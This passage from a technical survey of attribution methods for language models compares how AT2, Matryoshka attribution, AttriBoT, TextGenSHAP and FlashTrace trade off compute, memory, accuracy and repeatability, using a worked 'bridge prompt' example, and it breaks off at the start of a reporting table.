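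The evidence is more limited for larger changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used separate generic datasets for contexts and for reasoning, so they did not show that one set of coefficients works for both. ExpNet's leave-one-task-out tests support transfer between quite different tasks, but only for agreement with human markings on short texts. FastSHAP and stochastic amortization were tested on new inputs from the same datasets as their training examples.

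Coefficients do not carry over to another model, because each one belongs to a particular attention head, and head 4 in layer 19 of one model has no counterpart in another. The general pattern also differs: the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. A new model therefore needs its own ablations and training. AT2 also needs the attention weights, or the hidden states to recompute them, so it can't be used on a commercial model that returns only text.

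### Matryoshka attribution learns a ranking of components

Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka attribution also trains scores by gradient descent, but it scores a model's internal components, such as attention heads or individual neurons, for a whole task. It learns one fixed score per component, whereas AT2 learns a formula that takes in a new answer and returns scores for its sources.

The training data consists of pairs of prompts, a base and a counterfactual, such as the bridge prompt and its version with "14" in place of "12". All scores start at zero, and each training step does the following:

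1. Draw a random budget k between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Turn each score S_i into a mask value α_i = σ(S_i + c), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choose c so that the mask values sum to k.
3. Run the model on the base prompt, replacing each component's output with α_i times its own output plus (1 − α_i) times its output on the counterfactual.
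4. Adjust the scores so that the model still prefers the base answer.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask value rises with the budget, so the components kept under a small budget are also kept under a larger one, like the nested dolls in the method's name. Because the budget k changes at every training step, a single run produces a ranking for all budgets. Earlier mask-learning methods limit the number of components with a separate penalty and need a new run for each size.

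At the first training step, all scores are zero, so all n mask values equal k/n, and every component is the same fraction of the way from the counterfactual to the base. This point lies on the straight line that integrated gradients follows. Arora and colleagues prove that, averaged over the random budgets, a first step of plain gradient descent gives a weighted form of integrated gradients with the mean subtracted. The mean is subtracted because the budget is fixed, so raising one mask value must lower the others. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because they compute the gradient with some components already masked more than others.

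On the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find the components responsible for a task, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on average and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked components, measures the logit difference in favour of the base answer, and averages the result over different numbers of kept components. A model with every component replaced scores 0, and the intact model scores 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the logit difference was far larger with only the selected components kept than in the intact model. It is not clear that this makes the selection a more accurate account of how the model works. Matryoshka attribution is also trained directly on this logit difference. Arora and colleagues criticise the measure for having no upper limit and for giving little weight to small sets of components. They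 propose an alternative that only counts how often the base answer stays ahead, and report that Matryoshka attribution does well on that too. They also found that attribution scores learned on one task carry over to related tasks.

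## What does each method cost?

The time an attribution takes depends mainly on how often it runs the language model and how much text each run covers. A forward pass by a model with P parameters over T tokens takes about 2PT arithmetic operations, an estimate that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) use in *AttriBoT*. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens. Scoring a fixed response takes one such pass, whereas generating a new 100-token response takes 100 sequential steps.

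### Passes, memory and access

In the table, d is the number of sources, m the number of steps in integrated gradients, and M the number of random orders.

| Method | Runs per answer | Training | Extra memory | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, input × gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | none | activations of every layer | weights |
| AttnLRP, GIM | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | none | activations of every layer | weights |
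| Integrated gradients | m forward, m backward | none | the same for each step run in parallel | weights |
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 forward | none | little | log-probabilities |
| Permutation sampling | M(d − 1) + 2 forward | none | little | log-probabilities |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward | none | little | log-probabilities |
| TokenSHAP, MExGen without log-probabilities | 1 new response per altered prompt | none | none for the user | text only |
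| AT2 | under half a forward pass | 64,000 forward passes | attention weights or hidden states | weights and attention |
| FlashTrace | 1 forward, then about 1 more per hop | none | hidden states and attention weights | weights and attention |

The gradient rows apply when the user wants one set of scores for the whole answer. Scoring five sentences separately takes five backward passes, but a single set of ablations can be used for all five.

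Gradient methods need more memory than ablations because the backward pass uses the intermediate results of every layer, while an ablation can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. Attention weights also take up a lot of memory for long texts. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads computes 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens. At two bytes per weight, the full set takes about 2 GB for 1,000 tokens and 205 GB for 10,000.

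Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, don't store the attention weights. When one is used, AT2 recomputes the weights it needs from the model's hidden states. It needs only the weights for the answer's tokens, which take about 2 GB of memory for a 100-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt.

### Seconds on one graphics card

Huang and Chan timed several methods on IMDb film reviews, which the model had to label "Positive" or "Negative". They ran each model on a single NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada card with 48 GB of memory. The reviews probably averaged about 160 words, since 80 words remained in another test that kept each word with a uniformly random probability, which averages one half.

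| Method | Llama-3.1-8B (seconds) | Mistral-7B (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Input × gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.5 | 18.7 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.2 | 47.8 |

ReAGent replaces words with alternatives from a second model, RoBERTa. Value Zeroing sets the representation of one token at a time to zero. Both need many forward passes, and ReAGent would have taken longer if Huang and Chan hadn't reduced its settings to make it practical to run.

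Grad-ELLM is faster than saliency, probably because its gradient stops at the attention layers. Part of the difference may come from the software, since Huang and Chan ran the other methods through Inseq, a general-purpose library. Integrated gradients, using 16 steps processed eight at a time, took about ten times as long as saliency. At the same rate, 300 steps, the upper end of Sundararajan and colleagues' usual range, would take about two minutes.

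The table has no row for ContextCite, but the attention method gives a rough upper limit on its running time. The attention method needs one forward pass and took 0.31 seconds, so 32 ablations should take at most about 10 seconds on this hardware, and 256 should take at most about 80 seconds.

All these times are for explaining a single word. Grad-ELLM computes new scores for every token the model generates, so explaining a 100-token answer could take around 30 seconds instead of 0.32. ContextCite's time would grow much less, because a forward pass over a 160-word review and a 100-token answer takes only moderately longer than one over the review and a single word.

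### When does AT2 repay its training?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed AT2 for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, using one A100 card. Even when it had to recompute the attention weights, AT2 was more than twice as fast as a forward pass and eight times as fast as a backward pass. These ratios imply that a backward pass takes about four times as long as a forward pass.

The training set of 2,000 prompts with 32 ablations each required 64,000 forward passes. If another method costs c forward passes per answer, AT2 becomes cheaper overall after N answers, where

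$$N = \frac{64{,}000}{c - 0.5}$$

| Alternative | Cost per answer, c | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with 32 ablations | 32 | about 2,000 answers |
| Surrogate with 256 ablations | 256 | about 250 answers |
| One forward and one backward pass | 1 + 4 = 5 | about 14,000 answers |

The calculation assumes that training prompts are as long as the prompts to be explained. If the prompts to be explained were ten times longer, each forward pass on them would take about ten times as much compute, and the break-even point against 32 ablations would fall to about 200 answers. The calculation also leaves out writing the 2,000 training answers and fitting the coefficients. The count toward the break-even point restarts with every new language model.

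The figure for gradient methods is the least certain because it depends on how much compute a backward pass takes relative to a forward pass. In Huang and Chan's measurements, saliency took only twice as long as reading the attention weights, which suggests that the two passes take about the same compute. In that case c is 2 and the break-even point rises to about 43,000 answers. But if the user wants separate scores for each sentence of a five-sentence answer, a gradient method needs five backward passes. If each takes as much compute as four forward passes, c is 21 and AT2 breaks even after roughly 3,500 answers, assuming that it also uses half a forward pass for each sentence.

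AT2 is about as accurate as a surrogate with many ablations, so 250 answers is the fairest of the three break-even points for someone who needs that accuracy. A researcher who wants to explain 100 answers would still use less compute with ablations, which would take 25,600 forward passes.

### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, is a collection of shortcuts meant to make leave-one-out scores practical to compute for large models. It avoids repeated computation, tests large blocks of text before small ones, and replaces the large model with a smaller one.

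**Caching.** At each layer, a transformer computes a key and a value vector for every token, and these depend only on that token and earlier ones. Removing a sentence therefore leaves the vectors for everything before it unchanged, and AttriBoT reuses them. In the bridge prompt, removing A, B, C and D in turn leaves three, two, one and zero other sentences to recompute, a total of six instead of twelve. The model still has to process the answer each time, and the measured speedup was about 1.6 times rather than 2. The scores differ from the exact ones only by rounding errors.

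Caching is much less useful for ContextCite. When each sentence has a one-half chance of being removed, on average only one sentence comes before the first removed sentence, and the model has to recompute everything after that point.

**Hierarchical removal.** AttriBoT first removes whole paragraphs, one at a time, and keeps only the fraction with the largest effects. It joins these into a shorter context and then removes their sentences one at a time. Suppose a document has 20 paragraphs of five sentences each, and AttriBoT keeps four paragraphs. Exact leave-one-out processes 100 × 99 = 9,900 sentences across all its runs. The hierarchical version processes 20 × 95 for the paragraphs and 20 × 19 for the remaining sentences, or 2,280 in total, which makes it about 4.3 times faster.

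The method assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 70B, the two had a correlation of 0.97. But the assumption fails in the bridge example. If A, B, C and D were in four separate paragraphs, only D's paragraph would show an effect. Keeping half of the paragraphs would leave D and one arbitrary date sentence, which would then score 4 although its exact leave-one-out effect is 0. That score might be more useful to some readers, but it approximates the leave-one-out effect poorly.

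**Proxy models.** AttriBoT can also measure how removing sentences from the context changes the probability that a smaller proxy model assigns to the large model's answer. Liu and colleagues used models from the same family because they assumed that these respond to the context in similar ways. To improve accuracy, AttriBoT can use the proxy only to discard unimportant sentences and then rescore the rest with the large model. With an 8-billion-parameter proxy, the ten highest-ranked sentences included 85% of those with exceptionally large effects on the 70-billion-parameter model.

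| Shortcut | Speedup | Agreement with the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | 1.6 (measured) | nearly identical scores |
| Paragraphs before sentences | 4.3 (in the example above) | correlation of 0.97 between paragraph effects and summed sentence effects |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy | about 9 (calculated) | correlation of 0.94 |
| 1-billion-parameter proxy | about 70 (calculated) | correlation of 0.88 |

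These correlations may overstate the agreement on which sentences matter, since a few very large effects can produce a high correlation even if the rest of the ranking is wrong. So Liu and colleagues also used mean average precision, which measures how near the top of a ranking the most influential sentences appear. On this measure, AttriBoT was the most accurate method across a wide range of running times on all three question-answering datasets they tried. It matched ContextCite's accuracy in a small fraction of the time. However, they judged every method by how well it recovered leave-one-out effects, which ContextCite doesn't try to estimate.

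Combining the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. In realistic settings, scoring the sources then took about a thirtieth as long as generating the response. Mean average precision, which here measures agreement with passages that people had marked as relevant, fell by only 10% at a speedup of 300. Liu and colleagues report that the shortcuts preserve this agreement better than agreement with the large model's own scores, so the loss in faithfulness to the model must be larger.

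A proxy needs only the text of the large model's answer, so it could in principle explain a commercial model that returns only text. But the tests covered only proxies from the same family as the large model, and a proxy that has learned fewer facts may depend on a sentence that the large model could answer without.

### Shapley values for long documents

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) addresses a case that requires more computation, in which the model writes a new answer for each altered prompt. It estimates Shapley-style scores that credit a source with any increase in an answer's probability when the source is present, so the user doesn't have to choose a response in advance.

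Writing the answers token by token would dominate the cost, but altered prompts often lead to answers that have come up before. TextGenSHAP exploits this with a form of speculative decoding:

1. Store all the answers seen so far as a tree, in which answers with the same beginning share a branch.
2. For a new altered prompt, run the whole tree through the model's decoder in one step.
3. Follow the model's preferred token from branch to branch. If this path is already in the tree, accept the answer.
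4. Otherwise, generate the answer in the ordinary way and add it to the tree.

For the bridge prompt, the tree might soon contain "12 May", "May 12" and "I don't know". Suppose that answers average ten tokens and that 90 of 100 altered prompts lead to an answer already in the tree. Checking takes 100 decoder steps and writing the other ten answers takes another 100, compared with 1,000 steps without the tree. The accepted answers are exactly those that ordinary decoding would give, so this shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy.

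TextGenSHAP also uses FlashAttention, whose memory use grows in proportion to the length of the input rather than its square. This allowed Enouen and colleagues to process up to 20,000 tokens on a single GPU. For models that encode each passage separately, TextGenSHAP can reuse the encoded passages across subsets.

Like MExGen, TextGenSHAP scores large units before small ones. It goes from documents to sentences to words, so it can miss an important word in a document that scored low at the start. Enouen and colleagues report that their techniques reduced the time for token scores from hours to minutes, and for document scores to seconds.

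### Why reasoning takes the credit

Many recent models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and every ablation then has to process this text as well as the prompt. The user may also want to explain the reasoning itself. To explain M tokens in a text of N tokens, a method that handles one output token at a time needs M separate calculations, each covering up to N tokens. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, estimate that applying integrated gradients this way can take more than ten hours for an output of 5,000 tokens.

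Some gradient methods can explain a whole output with one backward pass. Derivatives add up, so a single backward pass from the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities gives the sum of their gradients. The same holds for AttnLRP's altered derivatives. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes AttnLRP as requiring one backward pass per output token, but this is true only if the user wants separate scores for each token. Speed comparisons that run a gradient method once per token therefore overstate the time needed for a single explanation of the whole output.

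Text that the model has already written can lower the prompt's attribution scores, as in the example of the birth year and the age, and reasoning can lower them for a whole answer. Suppose the model writes "Three sentences give 12 May, and the council puts the day first" before answering "12 May". If a removal test measures only the answer's probability, deleting A, B, C and D hardly lowers it, because the reasoning still contains the date in the right format. All four sentences score close to zero. These scores accurately measure their direct influence but don't show a user where the date came from.

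One remedy is to treat the reasoning as part of the output. The method then credits the four sentences for making the reasoning likely, but it also credits anything in the prompt that affected the reasoning's style or digressions. Another remedy is to have the model generate new reasoning for each ablation, which takes thousands of decoding steps every time.

Pan and colleagues illustrated the problem with one example, in which Qwen-3 8B had to find several linked facts in a long text. Reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. When the model answered directly, 26% of the key prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth. When it reasoned first, that share fell below the 10% expected from a random ranking.

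### FlashTrace

FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML conference, traces the answer back to the prompt through the reasoning. It builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), a method that breaks each layer's output into the contributions of earlier tokens. If y is the output vector at some position and z is one contribution to it, the score of z is

$$\mathrm{Prox}(z, y) = \max\bigl(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\bigr)$$

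This measures how much shorter y would be without z. For y = (3, 1) and z = (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. IFR repeats the calculation for every output token. FlashTrace adds up the output vectors of a whole span S and scores each earlier token's total contribution to the sum. An attention head's contribution from token j to token i is the attention weight α_ij times a vector v_j that doesn't depend on i, so the total is

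$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

FlashTrace therefore computes v_j only once and adds up ordinary numbers for the rest. For vectors with D entries, this reduces the operations per layer from on the order of M · N · D to N · (M + D).

Tracing back through the reasoning takes further rounds, or hops:

1. Score the prompt and the reasoning by their contribution to the answer.
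2. Take the reasoning tokens as the new span to explain, each weighted by its score from step 1.
3. Score the prompt by its contribution to this weighted span.
4. Multiply the new scores by the share of attribution that the reasoning received in step 1, and add them to the prompt's original scores.

Suppose that for the bridge answer, step 1 gives 90% to the reasoning and 2.5% to each of the four sentences. If step 3 gives 10% of the reasoning's share to each sentence and the remaining 60% to earlier parts of the reasoning, each sentence gets 2.5% + 90% × 10% = 11.5%. The four sentences together then have 46% of the attribution instead of 10%. The other 54% stays with the reasoning unless FlashTrace makes another hop, and Pan and colleagues used only one hop in their main experiments.

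FlashTrace took under 20 seconds for a span of 5,000 tokens and an input of 100, while IFR took over 38 minutes. Both ran on a machine with five A800 cards and 400 GB of graphics memory in total. Integrated gradients ran out of memory even on that machine for most examples from RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks. FlashTrace has an advantage mainly when the span is long. On HotpotQA questions with 2,048 tokens of context, AttnLRP took 1.19 seconds, FlashTrace 3.58 and IFR 5.10, although AttnLRP's scores were much less faithful.

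Pan and colleagues also checked whether the relevant text received high scores. RULER hides known facts in unrelated text, so they could measure the share of relevant tokens that scored in the top tenth of prompt tokens. They used contexts of 1,024 tokens and only examples that the model answered correctly.

| Task | AttnLRP | IFR | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve two facts | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
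| Retrieve eight facts | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Follow a chain of 4 variables | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Follow a chain of 10 variables | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| HotpotQA | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

FlashTrace does much better than the other two methods when the model has to follow a chain of variables, such as X2 = X1 and X3 = X2. It does only slightly better than IFR for two facts, and all three methods do worse than a random ranking for eight facts.

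It is less clear that tracing through the reasoning produces these gains. On MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, Pan and colleagues masked prompt tokens in order of score, highest first, and averaged the remaining probability of the reasoning and answer. Lower values are better. FlashTrace scored 0.127 with no recursive hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. A second measure, which also accounts for the size of the scores, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop. This is probably because both measures only compare the prompt's tokens with each other. If the reasoning takes credit from all of them about equally, their order stays the same.

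Scoring the whole span at once, as FlashTrace does, loses some accuracy. On the same questions, tracing every reasoning token separately took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72 and scored 0.116 on the masking test, about 10% better than FlashTrace. FlashTrace also can't show that a sentence counted against the answer, because its formula for Prox, like Grad-ELLM's ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

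*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restores the sign of each token's score. It multiplies the change that masking makes to a token's embedding by a slope from a backward pass, so a token that lowers the response's log-probability can get a negative score. The extra memory grows in proportion to text length. In the paper's own tests of finding facts hidden in long texts, DeltaTrace's recall was 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points higher than FlashTrace's.

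## Does the same answer get the same explanation twice?

Two people who explain the same answer with the same method can get different scores for four reasons. The method may have drawn different random ablations, the model may have written different text, the hardware may have rounded numbers differently, or someone may have retrained the learned attribution head.

| Cause of variation | Gradient methods | Sampling methods | Learned heads | If the response is fixed and scored by log-probability |
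|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ablations | no, unless the baseline is random | in every run | only during training | remains |
| Text generation | no | if every altered prompt gets a new response | only in the training answers | disappears |
| Rounding | yes | yes | yes | remains, but is usually small |
| Training of the head | no | no | yes | remains |

The last column covers the scores for a single response. The model may still write "12 May" for one user and "May 12" for another, which are different outputs to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by generating 500 responses to a prompt and explaining the most frequent one.

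### Random ablations

With 100 random orders, permutation sampling gives sentence A a score of 4K/100, where K is the number of orders in which A comes before B and C. D always scores 1.2, so D outranks A when K is 29 or less. K has a binomial distribution with a mean of 33.3, so this happens in 21% of runs, although A's exact Shapley value is higher than D's. Two independent runs disagree about whether D outranks A a third of the time. In about 60% of runs, D outranks at least one of the three date sentences.

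Sampling more orders would settle how D compares with A, B and C, but not how those three rank among themselves. Their exact values are equal, so which one comes first is random. Two runs rank the same sentence first only about a third of the time, however many orders they use.

Close scores cause the same problem in practice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers for tabular data rather than language models. They used KernelSHAP and filled in absent features with values from 100 randomly chosen rows of training data. For a neural network that predicts credit problems, they explained each applicant five times, and the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. Choosing the rows more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs.

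Even when the ranking changed, the distance between the two sets of scores almost never exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues had derived from random scores, so this common measure of stability rarely detected the reordering. The top features had similar scores, and a small change in them was enough to alter the order.

### A fixed seed repeats the error

A program draws random orders from a sequence that depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. With the same seed and software, permutation sampling uses the same 100 orders every time. If A comes first among the date sentences in 28 of them, A scores 1.12 in every run and D always outranks it. This ranking is wrong, but about one seed in five produces it, and rerunning the program with the same seed can't reveal the error.

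Gradient methods need no seed, but they can give the same wrong score on every run. The table compares several calculations of A's score with its Shapley value of 1.33. G is the earlier function that matches the bridge example on all 16 subsets but differs from it between them.

| Calculation | A's score | Typical change between runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 orders, new seed each time | 1.33 on average | 0.19 from the average | typically 0.19 |
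| 100 orders, one unlucky seed | 1.12 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.96 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 1.24 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Integrated gradients on G, exact integral | 4 | 0 | +2.67 |

The scores in the last row are identical on every run but have the largest error. Whether a score is wrong also depends on what it is meant to estimate. The plain gradient gives A a score of 0, which matches A's leave-one-out effect but not its Shapley value.

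Hwang and colleagues observed the same conflict between repeatability and accuracy when they replaced the random rows with a small set of cluster averages. The explanations changed much less from run to run, but on the credit data they were roughly three to eight times as far from the scores computed with the full training data as explanations based on random rows were. They note that the averages define a different target, so this gap isn't purely an error.

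A trained attribution head gives the same scores every time, but randomness in its training run affects all of them. In the earlier example, a module learns from 1,000 prompts like the bridge prompt, with one random order for each. Its score for A has a standard error of 0.06 across training runs, and about one run in 80 produces a module that ranks D above A. That module would repeat the error on every similar prompt, so averaging its scores over many answers wouldn't help. Training several heads on different random ablations would show how much the scores vary between training runs.

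### When the model writes a new answer each time

Scoring a fixed response avoids a lot of noise. With sentence A alone, one forward pass shows that the probability of "12 May" is 27%. Someone who can only read the model's text would have to generate about 300 responses and count the matches to estimate this probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Fixed scoring isn't possible with every model. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments because these gave users no log-probabilities. Tests on models that return only text can mix several causes of variation. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) ran the same attribution ten times, using 64 altered prompts each time, and found much steadier scores for GPT-3.5 than for Llama 3.1 or Claude 2.1. The test used a single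 prompt, and its one measure of spread can't separate variation due to the choice of altered prompts from variation due to randomness in the models.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, asked which properties of the Shapley value survive when the model's output is random. They considered three of its four defining requirements: efficiency (the scores sum to the total gain), symmetry (equal scores for interchangeable sources) and null player (zero for a source that adds nothing). They compared leave-one-out scores with three Shapley variants:

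- The plain variant generates a new response whenever the Shapley formula calls for a subset, even if that subset has come up before.
- The cached variant generates one response per subset and reuses it.
- The sliding-window variant calculates Shapley values within a small group of neighbouring sources while keeping all the others. It then moves the window along by one source and averages each source's scores.

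| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls for 10 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Cached | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Window of 3 | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

The plain variant loses efficiency because it evaluates the same subset more than once, and the calls can return different values. The value of {A} is used both as the result of adding A to the empty prompt and as the starting point for adding B. These two uses cancel in the total only if the values are the same, which caching ensures.

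Caching doesn't make the individual scores more accurate, though. Suppose each call returns the correct f for the bridge prompt plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each sentence's score then has a standard error of 0.29 with or without caching. The cached scores add up exactly to the difference between the stored values for the full and empty prompts, but this difference typically misses the true 5.2 by 0.71. The total of the uncached scores typically misses it by 0.58. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use.

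The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player are also weaker guarantees than they seem. Naudot and colleagues prove that two sources get equal scores if their measured contributions are equal in every subset. With noisy responses, the interchangeable sources A and B would almost never have equal measured contributions, so their scores would differ.

The sliding window fails even without noise. With a window of three, the first window of the bridge prompt contains A, B and C and gives each of them 1.33. The second contains B, C and D and always keeps A, so B and C get 0 and D gets 1.2. After averaging, the scores are 1.33, 0.67, 0.67 and 1.2. They add up to 3.87 instead of 5.2, and A gets twice as much as B only because it comes first. (The counterexample in *llmSHAP* leaves out the sources outside the window, which the algorithm keeps. Including them changes its numbers but not its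 conclusion.)

Naudot and colleagues tested the variants with GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2, which makes its responses vary only a little. The prompts listed a patient's symptoms and asked for a diagnosis, and each symptom was a source. The payoff was the similarity between the embedding of a new response and that of the response to the full list. They then measured the cosine similarity between each variant's scores and the plain variant's scores. The cached variant stayed closest to the plain variant as the number of symptoms changed, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and the window of three came in between.

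As the number of symptoms rose from 4 to 10, the running time of the plain and cached variants grew exponentially, while the other two variants' running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms. Naudot and colleagues conclude that a smaller window doesn't make the approximation proportionally worse, so the faster variants may be a reasonable compromise. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and one kind of prompt, with two timing runs per number of symptoms. The reference scores also contain noise, so even a variant that computed the exact expected values wouldn't match them perfectly.

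Another option is to generate several responses for each subset and average their payoffs. Using four responses would halve the noise in the example but require four times as many calls. The scores would still not add up exactly without caching.

### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

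A server may add numbers in a different order when it processes a different number of requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argue that this, more than random hardware timing, often explains why a model gives different outputs to the same prompt. The same calculation can repeat exactly for one batch of requests and give a slightly different result in another. Setting a seed doesn't help, because it controls only the random choices.

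Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in 12 configurations that differed in the type and number of graphics cards and in the batch size. The models always chose the most probable next token, which in theory gives the same text every time. For one reasoning model in BF16, over 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems differed between configurations at some point. In FP32, a 32-bit format, 2.2% did. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across configurations was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

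These differences are far smaller when the response is fixed. In one of their examples, the next word was going to be either "know" or "have". The probability of "know" was 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another, a difference of about 0.06 in log-probability. That was enough to change the word the model picked, after which the two texts could diverge completely. With a fixed response, the same difference would change f by only 0.06, compared with D's effect of 1.2.

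Small errors can add up over a long response. If each of 1,000 tokens shifted independently by 0.06, the total would typically shift by about 2. This estimate is pessimistic because the example comes from a point where two words were almost equally likely. But even small errors determine the ranking of sources that have almost no effect. Deleting A from the full prompt should change f by exactly 0, but rounding might give 0.01 in one run and −0.01 in the next.

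FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With this method, at most 3.4% of answers differed between configurations.

### Repeatable scores can still be unstable

A score is repeatable if running the same calculation again gives the same result. It is stable if it also holds up under changes that shouldn't matter much, such as a few more steps or slightly different wording. Integrated gradients is repeatable on the bridge prompt, but with 14 steps it gives A 1.194 and ranks D first, while with 15 steps it gives A 1.203 and ranks A first. The choice of baseline can also reverse the order, and moving A to the middle of the context would halve its score under the sliding window.

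The scores should change if a new wording makes the model rely on a different sentence, so a test of stability should also measure f with and without the relevant sentences. If those values stay the same but the scores change, the change comes from the attribution method.

A new version of the language model can also change the scores. Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time from yes/no questions about short passages and compared the effects across 11 models. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, agreed more closely than any other pair. Their squared correlation was 0.96 for answers and 0.83 for the effects of deleting sentences, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across all pairs, the median squared correlation for the effects was 0.45. A provider that updates a model without changing its name could therefore alter the explanations even if most answers stay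 the same.

Retraining can have a similar effect, although it may be small for easy tasks. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) used LRP to explain 100 fine-tuned models that differed only in their training randomness. All of them classified the test texts perfectly, and on a very simple task their explanations were almost identical. Shuffling the words of the training sentences made the explanations agree slightly less.

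### The Dead Salmons argument

Several methods for explaining AI models produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Saliency maps for images, for example, can still look reasonable after someone randomises the model's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested so many locations that some passed by chance.

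The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher should say which questions the explanation is meant to answer, how well it answers them, how uncertain it is and which alternatives the evidence rules out. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, and each has a counterpart in the bridge example.

| Failure | In the bridge example | Would more samples help? |
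|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 100 orders rank D above A | yes |
| Poor fit | the linear formula predicts 6.2 for the full context instead of 5.2 | no |
| Several explanations fit equally well | removals can't show which copy of the date the model used | no |
| The measurement doesn't match the claim | a leave-one-out score of 0 becomes "A is irrelevant" | no |

The paper describes the third failure as the most fundamental. When several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one. For the bridge answer, this would mean reporting that any one of A, B and C is enough to supply the date. New kinds of intervention can sometimes narrow the choice, but better estimates of the same measurements can't.

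To guard against false discoveries, the paper proposes running the whole analysis again on B randomised versions of the network. Let T be a measure of how well the explanation fits, such as the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of removing text. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{observed}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where T_b is the result for randomised network b. With 20 such networks, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the real one. If one does, it rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

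The paper's experiments apply this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than random guessing on every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information was already present in the words, and the random layers passed it on.

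For input attribution, the test suits some claims better than others. Removing text from the prompt also changes the output of a random network, and a good sampling method would measure those changes correctly. A high correlation on random networks would therefore show only that the correlation is no evidence of anything the model learned, and the method could still be accurate. Someone who claims only that D influenced this particular answer needs a different comparison, such as randomly reassigning the scores to the sentences and checking whether the real assignment predicts new ablations better. The paper says that different comparisons answer different questions and asks researchers to state which one they used.

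### What to report

Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution: how the method represents absent features, what it compares the input with, which path it follows, which altered inputs it samples, and which rule it uses to pass relevance back through the network. Not every method involves all five. A reader needs further details to repeat a calculation and judge its precision. A full record for the bridge answer might look like this.

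| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Response | "12 May", the most frequent of 500 responses |
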